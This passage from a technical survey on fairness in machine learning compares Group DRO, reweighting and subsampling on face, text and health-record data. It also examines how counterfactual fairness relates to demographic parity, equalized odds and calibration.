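2. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η sets how fast the weights change.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g.

Suppose the four cells start with weights of 0.25 and have losses of 0.3, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.4. With η = 0.1, one update raises the third cell's weight to 0.265. If the losses stayed the same, its weight would reach 0.94 after 50 updates. In practice, its loss should fall as its weight in training grows, and the weight then shifts to whichever cell now has the highest loss.

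Group DRO works poorly when a group's loss is high because its labels are wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a model trained on a group with very noisy labels either overfits the noise or ends with unequal losses. The method cannot distinguish a group that needs more weight from one whose labels no model could predict.

### Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

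In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs from CelebA. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. The table compares standard training and Group DRO at three levels of regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data.

| Regularisation | Average accuracy, standard | Average accuracy, Group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, standard | Worst-group accuracy, Group DRO |
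|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopping training early | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the default settings, both models classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs correctly in every group. All the losses were close to zero, so shifting weight between groups had almost no effect. Regularisation prevented a perfect fit. Standard training then produced low accuracy on the rare group, while Group DRO produced higher accuracy on that group but lowered average accuracy by one to three points.

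The pattern was weaker on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even with default regularisation, and early stopping raised it further to 86.0%.

Regularisation did not fully solve the problem of small groups. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, Group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test photographs in the smallest group, which had 56 training examples, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and the developer chooses C. This gives extra weight to the smallest groups, because their training loss predicts performance on new cases least reliably.

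*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) shows that fixed weights have the same weakness. If a straight line can separate all the positive training examples from all the negative ones, logistic regression trained for long enough settles on the line with the widest margin, the one whose nearest examples are as far away as possible. Doubling an example's weight does not move the example, so the line with the widest margin stays the same. The mathematical result covers linear models, but large networks behaved similarly in the experiments.

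Dropping examples can change the result because it changes which patterns fit the training data most easily. Suppose a model classifies women by their hair but labels every man as not blond. In the full CelebA training set, this rule fails only on the 1,387 blond men, fewer than 1% of the photographs, and a large network can memorise them. After subsampling, each of the four cells has 1,387 photographs, so the rule fails on a quarter of the training set. Learning to recognise blond hair in everyone now takes less memorisation than keeping the rule and memorising the exceptions.

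The experiments support this explanation. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with equal-cell weights on CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and the error rose above 60% in networks large enough to fit every training example. A large network trained on the subsampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, even though it used 3.4% of the photographs. Its average error was 11.1%, close to the small reweighted network's 11.3%.

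In simulations, making networks larger did not harm the worst group when the groups were equal in size or when the misleading feature predicted the label weakly enough. Large networks therefore do not always need subsampling. The risk is greatest when the misleading feature predicts the label correctly for nearly everyone in the training set.

### Simple balancing against specialised methods

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that the choice of method often mattered less than how they chose its settings. They compared seven methods on CelebA, Waterbirds, online comments and pairs of sentences. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

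One of the methods, Just Train Twice, needs no group labels for training. It trains a model briefly, then repeats the examples that model got wrong and trains again. The reweighting methods drew examples from rare cells or labels more often, which has the same effect on the average loss as multiplying their losses by a weight. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | Sentence pairs | Comments | Average |
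|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting by label | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Subsampling by label | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Reweighting by cell | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling by cell | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
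| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from the sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" often signal a contradiction, but only about 7% of the training pairs contain one. Subsampling discards more than 95% of the data to remove a shortcut that rarely applies. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that Group DRO did better because it can correct a mild association without fully removing it.

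Subsampling by label alone did worse than standard training on average. It balances positives and negatives but can discard many examples from the worst group, which has few to begin with.

Group labels were most valuable for choosing the settings. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 17.2 points for reweighting by cell, 14.9 for Group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling by cell. All three then did worse than standard training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy probably also explains much of the difference between standard training's 79.7% on CelebA here and its 41.1% in the 2019 experiment.

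Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first. It was seven times faster than Group DRO and depended less on regularisation. With only weak regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling by cell, 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for reweighting by cell.

Stopping training early also makes reweighting more like subsampling, because the reweighted batches repeat the few minority examples but leave out many of the majority examples. The researchers estimate that their best reweighted CelebA model was trained on only 44% of the majority photographs.

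### Why the choice of groups decides success

In those benchmarks, the researchers knew which association misled the model and used it to define the groups. A developer often knows only that a model does worse for one sex or race, and may balance the data by that attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows that balancing the data this way can fail.

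Their experiments imitate a real case in which a chest X-ray model did better for one sex than the other. Resampling by sex did not help. Later work found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and monitoring wires, which the model used as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the gap between the sexes disappeared.

Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with this structure. In one, patients with a pacemaker usually had fluid around the lungs, and those without one usually did not. In the training data, this pattern held for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. It did not hold in the test data. They then applied Group DRO and resampling with different definitions of the groups. The table averages the results over both methods and all four datasets. It uses pacemakers and sex to stand for the equivalent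 features in the other three datasets. Both measures compare the sexes, regardless of how the training groups were defined.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-off sex | Accuracy gap between sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Sex, pacemaker and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
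| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Balancing by sex did not reduce the gap, because no pair of weights for men and women can remove an association that holds within both sexes. The gap rose slightly, but by less than the variation between runs. Balancing by pacemaker and label halved the gap without using sex. Balancing by sex as well reduced it further, because balancing only by pacemaker and label introduces an association between sex and disease.

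Exactly how the groups were defined mattered less. Splitting them into smaller subgroups made little difference, and the methods still beat standard training when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong.

Alloula and colleagues cite several larger benchmarks, including one on medical images, in which methods for reducing bias gave inconsistent results and often failed to beat standard training. They suspect that poorly chosen groups caused some of these failures. Their own experiments cover only misleading associations, so they do not show which groups to use when a group has too few examples or biased labels.

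### Results for faces and text

With many attributes, developers have to balance many small groups. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) trained two types of network to classify faces as male or female. They defined groups by combining demographic attributes with features of the photograph, such as lighting, blur and glasses. With standard training, the networks classified 92% to 99% of faces correctly overall but only 66% to 91% in the worst group.

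The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on three face datasets. The first figure in each pair is for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the second is for ViT-B/16, a transformer.

| Method | UTKFace | FairFace | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65.9 / 74.2 | 71.7 / 71.4 | 91.4 / 90.6 |
| Balanced sampling | 69.1 / 76.7 | 71.7 / 74.1 | 91.4 / 90.6 |
| Reweighting by group | 74.2 / 75.0 | 74.3 / 71.4 | 92.5 / 91.1 |
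| Group DRO | 72.7 / 78.6 | 71.0 / 74.2 | 89.6 / 88.6 |

Reweighting was the safest choice, raising worst-group accuracy in five of the six experiments and leaving it unchanged in the other. The weights were moderate because they grew with the inverse square root of group size and were capped at 3. Group DRO gave the largest improvement for ViT-B/16 on UTKFace but lowered worst-group accuracy in three experiments, including both CelebA experiments.

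The decimals make these differences look more certain than they are. Accuracies of 70.97% and 74.19%, which appear several times in the unrounded results, correspond to 22 and 23 correct answers out of 31. One photograph could account for a three-point difference in a group of that size. Aslam and colleagues also trained each model with only one random seed.

For text, a language model can write new examples for a rare cell instead of repeating the old ones. *AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) describes a method that does this without group labels. The method clusters training texts by their meaning and by the classifier's predictions, then finds labels that are rarer in a cluster than in the whole dataset. A language model rewrites the hardest-to-classify examples with those labels, and the classifier trains on the enlarged set.

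On five datasets, this method beat Group DRO by 0.3 to 4.2 points on the worst group's score. It also beat Just Train Twice on all five. The main comparison leaves out standard training, so it doesn't show how much each method improved on standard training.

### Results for opioid treatment

In models trained on health records, Kamiran and Calders's weights can remove most of a large gap in error rates. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) predicted which outpatients would stop treatment for opioid addiction early, using data on 366,825 treatment episodes in the United States. The table gives the difference in false positive rate between Black and white patients, where a false positive is a wrong prediction that a patient would stop early.

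| Model | Gap, standard training | Gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Random forest | 25.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Boosted decision trees | 26.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Neural network | 28.3 points | 4.3 points |

The original gap was far larger than the difference in the labels, in which 60% of Black patients and 53% of white patients stopped early. In the full dataset, Kamiran and Calders's formula gives weights of about 0.90 for Black patients who stopped early and 1.15 for those who did not, and weights close to 1 for white patients. Such small changes probably had a large effect because the models were weak, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.69. Many patients probably had predicted risks near the cut-off, where a slight shift changes the decision.

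Wang and colleagues found that reweighting, like the two other methods they tested, often raised the error rate for at least one group even as it narrowed the gaps between groups. A clinic that used the predictions to allocate counselling would flag more patients from that group who did not need it.

Reweighting had mixed results for age. It reduced the gap in false positive rates between patients over 55 and younger adults from 10.8 to 2.6 points for logistic regression, but increased it from 5.3 to 7.5 points for boosted trees and from 4.4 to 7.4 points for the neural network. The ratio of the lowest to the highest false positive rate among three age groups improved for all four models.

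### When weighting one attribute harms another

Weights that balance one attribute can unbalance others. Suppose that group 1 in the worked example has 180 positives and 120 negatives of each sex. In group 2, 90 of the 120 positives are men, and the 280 negatives are evenly split. Before weighting, 51% of men and 45% of women have positive labels. Kamiran and Calders's weights equalise the two groups' positive rates, but they also give more weight to group 2's positives, who are mostly men. The weighted rates become 53% for men and 42% for women, so the gap between the sexes grows from 6 to 10 percentage points.

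Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, observed such a side effect in records of 14,263 orthopaedic patients. Their model predicted whether a patient would have moderate or severe pain the day after surgery. They compared groups by the ratios of their error rates and other measures, and counted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair.

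Under standard training, the false positive rate for patients who were not white was 1.36 times the rate for white patients. Weighting by race improved fairness between the races. Weighting by neighbourhood deprivation reduced bias between richer and poorer areas but made racial bias worse. False positive rates remained unequal between the races, and the model's overall rates of predicting severe pain now also differed too much.

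Weighting by language created bias. Before weighting, the ratios between patients who did not speak English and those who did were all within the fair range. Weighting raised the ratio of true positive rates from 0.91 to 1.35 and lowered the ratio of false positive rates from 0.84 to 0.29. Only 229 patients, 1.6% of the total, did not speak English, and 109 of them had little or no pain.

The model became less accurate for English speakers as a result. A true positive rate cannot exceed 100%, so a ratio of 1.35 implies that the model identified at most about 74% of English speakers who would have significant pain, down from 82%. Equal-cell weights would be even riskier in such data. Each of the 109 patients would count about 50 times as much as an English speaker with the same outcome, so a few unusual patients could change the model for everyone.

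Davoudi and colleagues did not try to balance two attributes at once, because combining them with the pain outcome would have produced too many small subgroups.

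## Whether counterfactual fairness closes the gaps between groups

Counterfactual fairness compares each person with their own counterfactual, whereas demographic parity and equalized odds compare groups. In several of the experiments above, the counterfactual gap nearly closed but the groups still had unequal error rates. However, a model that uses only the background factors does satisfy demographic parity if those factors are independent of the sensitive attribute A.

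### Why independent background factors lead to demographic parity

Independence means that the background factors U have the same distribution in every group, so any prediction computed from U alone does too. Among the ten invented applicants, a cut-off of 60 on the score accepts two of the five with A = 0 and four of the five with A = 1, while accepting everyone with U of at least 5 admits three of the five in each group.

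The result extends to counterfactually fair models that also use features A affects. Write Ŷ_a for a person's prediction when A is set to a. Then

P(Ŷ_a = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_{a′} = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_{a′} = y | A = a′)

The left side describes the actual predictions in group a, and the right side those in group a′. The first equality is counterfactual fairness, averaged over everyone in group a. The second holds if people in group a, given the value a′ instead, would on average resemble the people already in group a′. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability. Random assignment justifies it in a drug trial, but job applicants' race and sex are not randomly assigned.

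### Where the assumption breaks down

In law school admissions, ignorability means that if the male applicants had been born female, their college grades and exam scores would be indistinguishable from those of the actual female applicants (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022, *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*). Many men who applied in the 1950s would not have gone to college if they had been born female. Birth sex may be close to random in a whole population, but a dataset usually covers people who got through some earlier selection. Fawkes and colleagues prove that, even if ignorability holds in the whole population, truly counterfactually fair predictors are guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity only if ignorability also holds among the people selected.

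A counterfactually fair rule can still admit groups at different rates if A affects who applies. In the test-score equation, X = 50 + 10A + U, suppose U is spread evenly from −15 to 15 in both groups, but only people who score at least 55 apply. Applicants with A = 0 then have U of at least 5, while those with A = 1 have U of at least −5. A school that admits every applicant with U of at least 10 is counterfactually fair, but it admits half of the applicants with A = 0 and a quarter of those with A = 1.

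A developer who sees only the applicants will also get the equations wrong. The applicants' scores average 60 for A = 0 and 65 for A = 1, so the residual method estimates the effect of A as 5 points instead of 10. The method then treats an applicant with A = 0 and a score of 60 as equal to one with A = 1 and a score of 65, although their true values of U are 10 and 5.

Fawkes and colleagues make the same point about a severe disability. A disabled student who qualifies for law school is probably exceptional, but a model fitted to applicants would treat an average disabled applicant like an average applicant without the disability. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that a counterfactually fair predictor ranks a disabled applicant at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same score. Both points can be true, as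 in the example, where two applicants score 60 and the residual method puts the one with A = 0 ahead by 5 points, when the correct lead is 10.

Ignorability cannot hold in some datasets. The Adult census data include everyone in the census who met fixed conditions, such as working some hours and earning more than $100 a year. Women were about 0.48 times as likely as men to be selected. Under ignorability, a person's chance of selection, relative to the average for their sex, would stay the same if their sex changed. A woman who met the conditions was certain to be selected, so her male counterpart would have a selection probability of 1/0.48, or about 2.1, which is impossible.

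Demographic parity can also fail because a model uses a feature that differs between groups but that A does not cause. For example, a child's neighbourhood of birth may differ by race without being an effect of the child's race. Counterfactual fairness permits a model to use the neighbourhood, as Silva points out, so the groups' acceptance rates can differ.

Path-specific fairness, which allows some effects of A, can also permit unequal rates. In the Berkeley case described earlier, the university admitted 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, show that, without hidden common causes, the original definition of counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity here. That definition would therefore count the admissions as unfair even if every department treated men and women alike, whereas a path-specific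 definition might not. Comparing admission rates within departments can also mislead, because a hidden factor might influence both choice of department and admission.

### The claim that the two criteria are equivalent

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, go further and argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity imply each other. They prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when the latent variables U are independent of the protected attribute A. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define each person's latent variable as that prediction. A second predictor returns this variable. Demographic parity makes the variable independent of A, and changing A while holding the variable fixed leaves the second predictor's output unchanged, so the second predictor is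 counterfactually fair.

Silva, who helped create counterfactual fairness, objects that a proof cannot turn a number computed from a prediction into a cause of someone's features by calling it a latent variable. Suppose that, among the ten applicants, a model accepts the three highest scorers with A = 0 and the three lowest scorers with A = 1. It accepts 60% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. But it rejects applicant 6, who scored 81, and would have accepted them with A = 0 and a score of 71, so it is not counterfactually fair. The proof avoids this conclusion only by treating rejection as a trait that applicant 6 would have had whether A was 0 or 1.

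Silva's own counterexample uses a more sensible model, which standardises each score within its group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A

Here μ_A and σ_A are the group's mean and standard deviation. Scores follow a bell curve in each group, so the predictions have the same distribution in both and satisfy demographic parity. Each person has two potential scores, one for each value of A, with correlation ρ. Someone with a prediction of z would have a counterfactual prediction with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ².

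If ρ = 1, an applicant with a prediction of 1.5 also has a counterfactual prediction of 1.5, and the model is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, the applicant's counterfactual prediction averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If ρ = −1, it is −1.5, as under the rank-reversing generator in the section on generated patients. We cannot estimate ρ from any dataset, because nobody takes the test with both values of A.

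Demographic parity therefore implies counterfactual fairness only under further causal assumptions, such as that people keep their rank when A changes. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* had already shown that the implication can fail for a given causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge this but reply that, in the case they consider, they may choose the causal model. But a counterfactual test has little value if a developer can choose the causal model to fit the predictions.

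So counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, given ignorability and the original definition, but the converse does not hold. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still cites the equivalence of the two as an established result and rejects counterfactual fairness partly on that basis.

### Two simple corrections against three causal algorithms

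Rosenblatt and Witter also tested whether developers need causal methods at all. On the law school data, they compared the three levels of Kusner and colleagues' method with two corrections to an ordinary model's predictions. The first correction matches each group's mean and spread to those of the whole population:

ŷ = μ + σ(ȳ − μ_a)/σ_a

where ȳ is the original prediction. If a group's predictions have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the population's have 0 and 1, a prediction of −0.1 becomes 0.5. The second correction uses ranks. Someone at the 70th percentile of their group receives the prediction at the 70th percentile of the population.

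The table gives the typical error (RMSE) and the Kruskal-Wallis H statistic, which measures how much the ranks of predictions differ between four groups defined by race and sex. With four groups, an H above 7.8 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Method | RMSE | H |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.881 | 829 |
| "Level 1": all features except race and sex | 0.933 | 221 |
| Level 2: latent knowledge | 0.936 | 0.35 |
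| Level 3: residuals | 0.908 | 69.3 |
| Mean-and-spread correction | 0.919 | 0.17 |
| Rank correction | 0.921 | 0.04 |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the two corrections outperform all three causal algorithms in fairness, accuracy and speed. The accuracy figures do not fully support this, since the residual method had a lower error than either correction. However, the residual method failed the demographic parity test, and the residuals differed significantly between the four groups. Rosenblatt and Witter report similar findings on loan applications from the Home Credit dataset and on synthetic health records, but put those results in an online repository.

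Silva objects to how two of the algorithms were implemented. Level 1 should use only features that race and sex do not affect, but the implementation uses every feature except race and sex themselves. This is the "unawareness" approach that counterfactual fairness was meant to replace. The residual method's high H statistic suggests that the fitted equations were wrong, because correct error terms would have been independent of race and sex. The statistic is therefore evidence against that causal model, but provides little evidence about counterfactual fairness itself.

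The two sides also disagree about rankings. Both corrections preserve the order of people within each group, but the causal algorithms considerably reordered a sample of 40 Black men. Rosenblatt and Witter consider a stable order more trustworthy. Silva replies that law school grades are hard to predict, so methods that use different information will naturally rank people differently. He found that the full regression's ranking of Black students agreed only weakly with the ranking by their actual grades.

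These objections don't undermine the comparison with latent knowledge, in which the corrections had lower errors, 0.919 and 0.921 against 0.936. This result is consistent with theory. Under ignorability, every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, but not every predictor that satisfies demographic parity is counterfactually fair. The most accurate predictor with demographic parity is therefore at least as accurate as the most accurate counterfactually fair one, so a developer who wants only demographic parity has little reason to build a causal model.

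### Why demographic parity can conflict with equalized odds

Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of another are truly positive, and a model ranks everyone perfectly. It accepts the top 40% of each group to satisfy demographic parity.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Truly positive | 50 | 30 |
| Accepted | 40 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 14% |
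| Accepted people who are truly positive | 100% | 75% |

The model has to reject ten qualified people in group 1 and accept ten unqualified people in group 2. Its accuracy falls from a possible 100% to 90%. It also violates equalized odds, because the two groups' true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points and their false positive rates by 14.

Improving the model does not remove this conflict. If both groups have a true positive rate of t and a false positive rate of f, a group with a share p of positives has an acceptance rate of tp + f(1 − p). When the groups' shares of positives differ by 20 percentage points, their acceptance rates differ by (t − f) × 20 points. At t = 90% and f = 10%, the difference is 16 points. It disappears only if t = f, when the model accepts unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones.

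The last row of the table shows that the model also fails calibration, which requires that people with the same prediction turn out to be positive equally often in each group. Ferrara notes that when groups have different shares of positives, calibration and equalized odds also conflict, except in special cases.

How much the conflict matters depends on why the shares differ. If A causes the difference, Kusner and colleagues argue, a fair model should aim at the closest approximation to the recorded label that A does not cause, rather than at the label itself. That target is independent of A, so the criteria no longer conflict. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) makes a similar argument about data adjusted to represent a world in which A has no effect. Both proposals change the target, so a model that meets the new one may still violate equalized odds on the original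 labels.

Counterfactual fairness and equalized odds can also disagree because they test a model on different examples. Garg and colleagues describe two identities that appear in entirely separate contexts. For example, comments about one group might appear only in discussions of sport, and comments about the other only in discussions of religion. A toxicity classifier that is right about every real comment satisfies equalized odds, but it may still change its answer whenever someone swaps the identity terms, because the swapped comments never occur in the data. Another classifier might ignore identity terms, and so pass every swap test, but judge comments about sport correctly and comments about religion badly. Its error rates would then differ greatly between the groups.

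### Which group criterion matches which kind of bias

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) use the origin of the bias to determine which group criterion a counterfactually fair model will satisfy in each of three cases.

| Source of bias | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error: A affects the recorded label but not the true outcome | Police detect more of the crimes committed by one race | Demographic parity |
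| Selection on the label: A and the outcome affect who enters the data | Wealthier patients and sick patients are more likely to have laboratory tests | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors: A and the features affect who enters the data | A bank has records only of its customers, who chose it partly because of their finances | Calibration |

In each case, a counterfactually fair model uses only the part of the features that A does not affect. With measurement error, that part is independent of A, so the groups receive the same distribution of predictions. With selection on the label, that part becomes associated with A, but only through the label, so the association disappears among people with the same label. With selection on predictors, A adds no information about the label once that part is known, so the predictions are calibrated across groups.

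When selection into the data depends on the label, a model can satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups. A hospital's data contain 100 sick patients from each group, 100 healthy patients from group 1 and only 20 from group 2. The error rates stay equal across groups, but the model flags 90 of the 200 patients in group 1 (45%) and 82 of the 120 in group 2 (68%).

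These matches depend on the strong assumption that the association between A and the label is "purely spurious", meaning that once A is known, only the part of the features that A does not affect can help to predict the label. If race has a real effect on the outcome, for example through unequal schooling, this assumption would usually be false.

Anthis and Veitch state the matches between counterfactual fairness and group criteria as equivalences, and suggest that developers could use group methods to achieve counterfactual fairness. But inferring counterfactual fairness from a group criterion also requires assuming that no effects of A cancel out exactly. A model trained to satisfy demographic parity may depend on such a cancellation, as Silva's standardised scores do. If the causal structure is right, failing the matching test is good evidence that a model is not counterfactually fair,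 but passing is weaker evidence that it is, especially if training enforced the criterion.

### When the fair model is also the most accurate

Fairness seems to reduce accuracy partly because developers usually measure accuracy on data with the same bias as the training set. Anthis and Veitch prove that in a population without the bias, the best counterfactually fair model is also the most accurate model if the bias came from selection on predictors. The same is true for selection on the label if positive labels are equally common in the training data and the unbiased population. There is no such guarantee if the bias came from measurement error, because the training data never contain the true labels.

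They tested this on the Adult census data with an invented attribute, A, set to 1 for half of the people. For those people, they changed the recorded race to "Other" with 80% probability, so that A affected a feature. They then added each kind of bias in turn. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Bias added | Standard model, biased data | Fair model, biased data | Standard model, unbiased data | Fair model, unbiased data | Model trained on unbiased data |
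|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.83 | 76.95 | 80.31 | 82.04 | 86.74 |
| Selection on the label | 87.71 | 86.10 | 85.66 | 86.63 | 86.55 |
| Selection on predictors | 86.59 | 86.58 | 87.00 | 86.99 | 86.80 |

With measurement error, the fair model looked almost six points worse on the biased data but was nearly two points better on the unbiased data, though still far behind a model trained on correct labels. Selection on the label caused a similar but smaller reversal, and selection on predictors made no difference.

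The fair model also satisfied the expected criterion in each case. With measurement error, the gap in demographic parity was 0.05 percentage points and the gap in equalized odds was 9.1 points. With selection on the label, these gaps were 13.2 and 0.2 points. The simulation was built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so it is not evidence of how often real data satisfy them.

### The accuracy cost on the recorded labels

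If A does affect the outcome, exact counterfactual fairness has an unavoidable cost on the recorded labels. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, calculate it. They assume that U is independent of A and that a person's features and A determine U exactly. The most accurate fair prediction is then

P(A = a) · f\*(x, a) + P(A = a′) · f\*(x′, a′)

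where f\* is the most accurate unconstrained model and x′ the person's counterfactual features. It averages the predictions for the person and their counterfactual, weighted by how common each value of A is.

Suppose a quarter of the population has A = 0, and everyone has a 40% chance of success with A = 0 and an 80% chance with A = 1. The fair prediction is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 80% = 70% for everybody. For squared error, the cost is

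Var(A) · E[(difference between the two predictions)²]

which here is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.4² = 0.03. The mean squared error rises from 0.18 to 0.21. The cost grows with the square of A's effect on the outcome and, for a given effect, is highest when the groups are equal in size. It is zero if people with the same U have the same expected outcome whatever their A, as with the ten applicants. For classifiers trained with the usual logarithmic loss, the cost is the amount of information that A gives about the label to someone who already knows U.

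Under these assumptions, no method can achieve exact counterfactual fairness with a smaller loss of accuracy. A penalty such as counterfactual pairing can lose less only if it leaves some counterfactual gap, and many methods lose more. In simulations with exact counterfactuals, Zhou and colleagues compared averaging the predictions with training on U and with using Zuo and colleagues' averaged features. All three closed the counterfactual gap, and averaging the predictions gave the lowest error.

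Averaging can correct an existing model without retraining it, but it needs accurate counterfactuals. If a model's prediction changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, and the counterfactual features are wrong by at most ε, the average remaining gap is at most Lε. Suppose predictions change by up to 2 percentage points for each point on a test. If a developer thinks A adds ten points to the test score when it adds four, each counterfactual score is wrong by six points, and the remaining gap could be as large as 12 percentage points.

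Estimated counterfactuals can also be unlike anything in the training data, which makes a model's predictions on them less reliable. Zhou and colleagues therefore add them to the training set with the original labels, a method called counterfactual augmentation, and then average the predictions as before. On law school data simulated from a fitted model, this combination had lower error and a smaller counterfactual gap than training on inferred background factors or using averaged features.

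## What direct comparisons found

Gaps between groups vary so much across datasets that experiments on different data cannot show whether counterfactual training or reweighting works better. A useful comparison trains a model with each method on the same examples, then measures the counterfactual gap as well as the gaps between groups. Jung and colleagues made one of the fullest comparisons of this kind, using photographs of faces, and first presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.

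### Editing and screening the photographs

Measuring a counterfactual gap on faces requires pairs of photographs that differ only in the person's apparent sex. Jung and colleagues made these with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures following written instructions such as "turn the woman into a man". They edited 720 test photographs from CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, and 632 from LFW, where it is to recognise smiling. Each combination of sex and label had the same number of photographs.

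Most of the edits failed, either changing almost nothing or altering features that should have stayed the same. Five annotators judged every pair on a list of features including facial hair, jawline and hairline, and the researchers kept the pairs that at least three approved. That left 230 pairs from CelebA and 144 from LFW. Five other annotators then checked these pairs. By majority vote, the apparent sex had changed in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs, while hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% and 93.8%.

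When annotators screened the CelebA pairs, they rejected 80% of the edits to photographs of men but only 57% of the edits to photographs of women, so about two-thirds of the remaining pairs start from a photograph of a woman. There are also so few pairs that a single photograph can change the counterfactual gap by 0.4 percentage points on CelebA and 0.7 on LFW.

### How the researchers trained and tuned each method

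Jung and colleagues trained the same type of network with every method and averaged the results over four random seeds. For the counterfactual methods, they also edited the training photographs with InstructPix2Pix, but did not screen the edited images. They measured accuracy and the equalized-odds gap on the original test photographs.

This design gives the counterfactual methods an advantage on the counterfactual gap, because they train on photographs edited by the same program that produced the test pairs, while reweighted models train only on unedited ones. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness* (Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in tabular data, where a method tends to score best on counterfactuals it generated itself.

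The researchers also tuned the counterfactual methods by the counterfactual gap on validation data and the group methods by the equalized-odds gap, considering only settings that kept at least 98% of standard training's accuracy. The choice of measure matters most for counterfactual pairing, for which they tried penalty strengths from 0.01 to 100. Subsampling and ordinary reweighting have no comparable strength to adjust. A weaker pairing penalty than the one they chose might have produced a smaller equalized-odds gap. In the toxicity experiment of Garg and colleagues, for instance, only the weakest penalty improved every measure.

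### Results on faces

The table gives accuracy and the counterfactual gap in percent, and the equalized-odds gap in percentage points. "Reweighting" uses Kamiran and Calders's weights. "Repeated reweighting" alternates for 14 rounds between training the model briefly and adjusting each group's weight according to the remaining unfairness.

| Method | CelebA accuracy | Counterfactual gap | Equalized-odds gap | LFW accuracy | Counterfactual gap | Equalized-odds gap |
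|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 90.85 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Subsampling | 95.44 | 9.13 | 42.95 | 90.43 | 18.19 | 6.75 |
| Reweighting | 95.16 | 5.50 | 24.21 | 90.87 | 18.68 | 6.92 |
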